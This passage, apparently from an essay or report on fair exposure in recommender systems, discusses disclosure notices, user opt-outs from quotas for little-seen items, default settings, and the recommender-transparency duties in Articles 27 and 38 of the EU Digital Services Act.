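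Disclosure removes that risk and tells users the real cause. In the film experiment, a short notice above the list did not change what people chose or how they rated the quality. But it did little to inform them, since it raised perceived fairness most where there was nothing to disclose. A useful disclosure has to be specific enough that it would be false if the system did nothing, for example "we keep two of these five places for films that few people have seen". Khan and Herder advise informing people before they choose, which would give such a notice more influence, and some of the students worried about that influence. A plain sentence above the whole list, with a link to the reasons, would meet most of the students' wishes without singling out any film.

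Letting users switch the fairness rule off is the best answer to the charge of manipulation, but it weakens the guarantee to suppliers. Suppose 1,000 users each see five films, and the platform promises tail films two-fifths of all places, which is 2,000. If 700 users opt out and get no tail films, the other 300 have only 1,500 places between them, so the platform would break its promise even if it showed them nothing but tail films. Even with far fewer opt-outs, the users who support fairness would bear the burden for everyone else, the problem that Farastu, Mattei and Burke describe for corrections aimed at users with flexible tastes.

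The control's default setting may matter more than whether there is a control. Many listeners left the nationality slider untouched, and users of a real service would probably do the same with a setting they seldom see. A platform could therefore turn fairness on for everyone, tell them so and let them turn it off, and still keep most of the exposure. Some of the students would have liked a weaker nudge, although leaving fairness off by default would also nudge users, in the other direction.

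### What EU law requires

In the European Union, saying nothing about how recommendations are made may be unlawful. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must give at least the criteria that matter most in determining what users see and the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways to order a list, users must be able to switch between them easily where the list appears.

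The article doesn't mention fairness, so whether a boost for tail items counts depends on how much it matters to the ranking. A quota that fills two of every five places almost certainly counts. A single reserved place in a long stream of videos is harder to classify, because it hardly affects the stream but determines what appears in that place.

Even when the boost counts, the platform can meet the duty with a general statement in its terms and conditions. It doesn't have to label each item or put a notice beside the list, so most users might never learn of the rule. The duty covers only platforms that publish material supplied by others, such as marketplaces and video-sharing sites, and exempts small companies. It probably wouldn't apply to a broadcaster that streams films it has licensed.

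The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't give users a right to switch off a fairness rule. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's preferences. A chart of the most-played songs would meet that requirement, although it would give long-tail songs no exposure.
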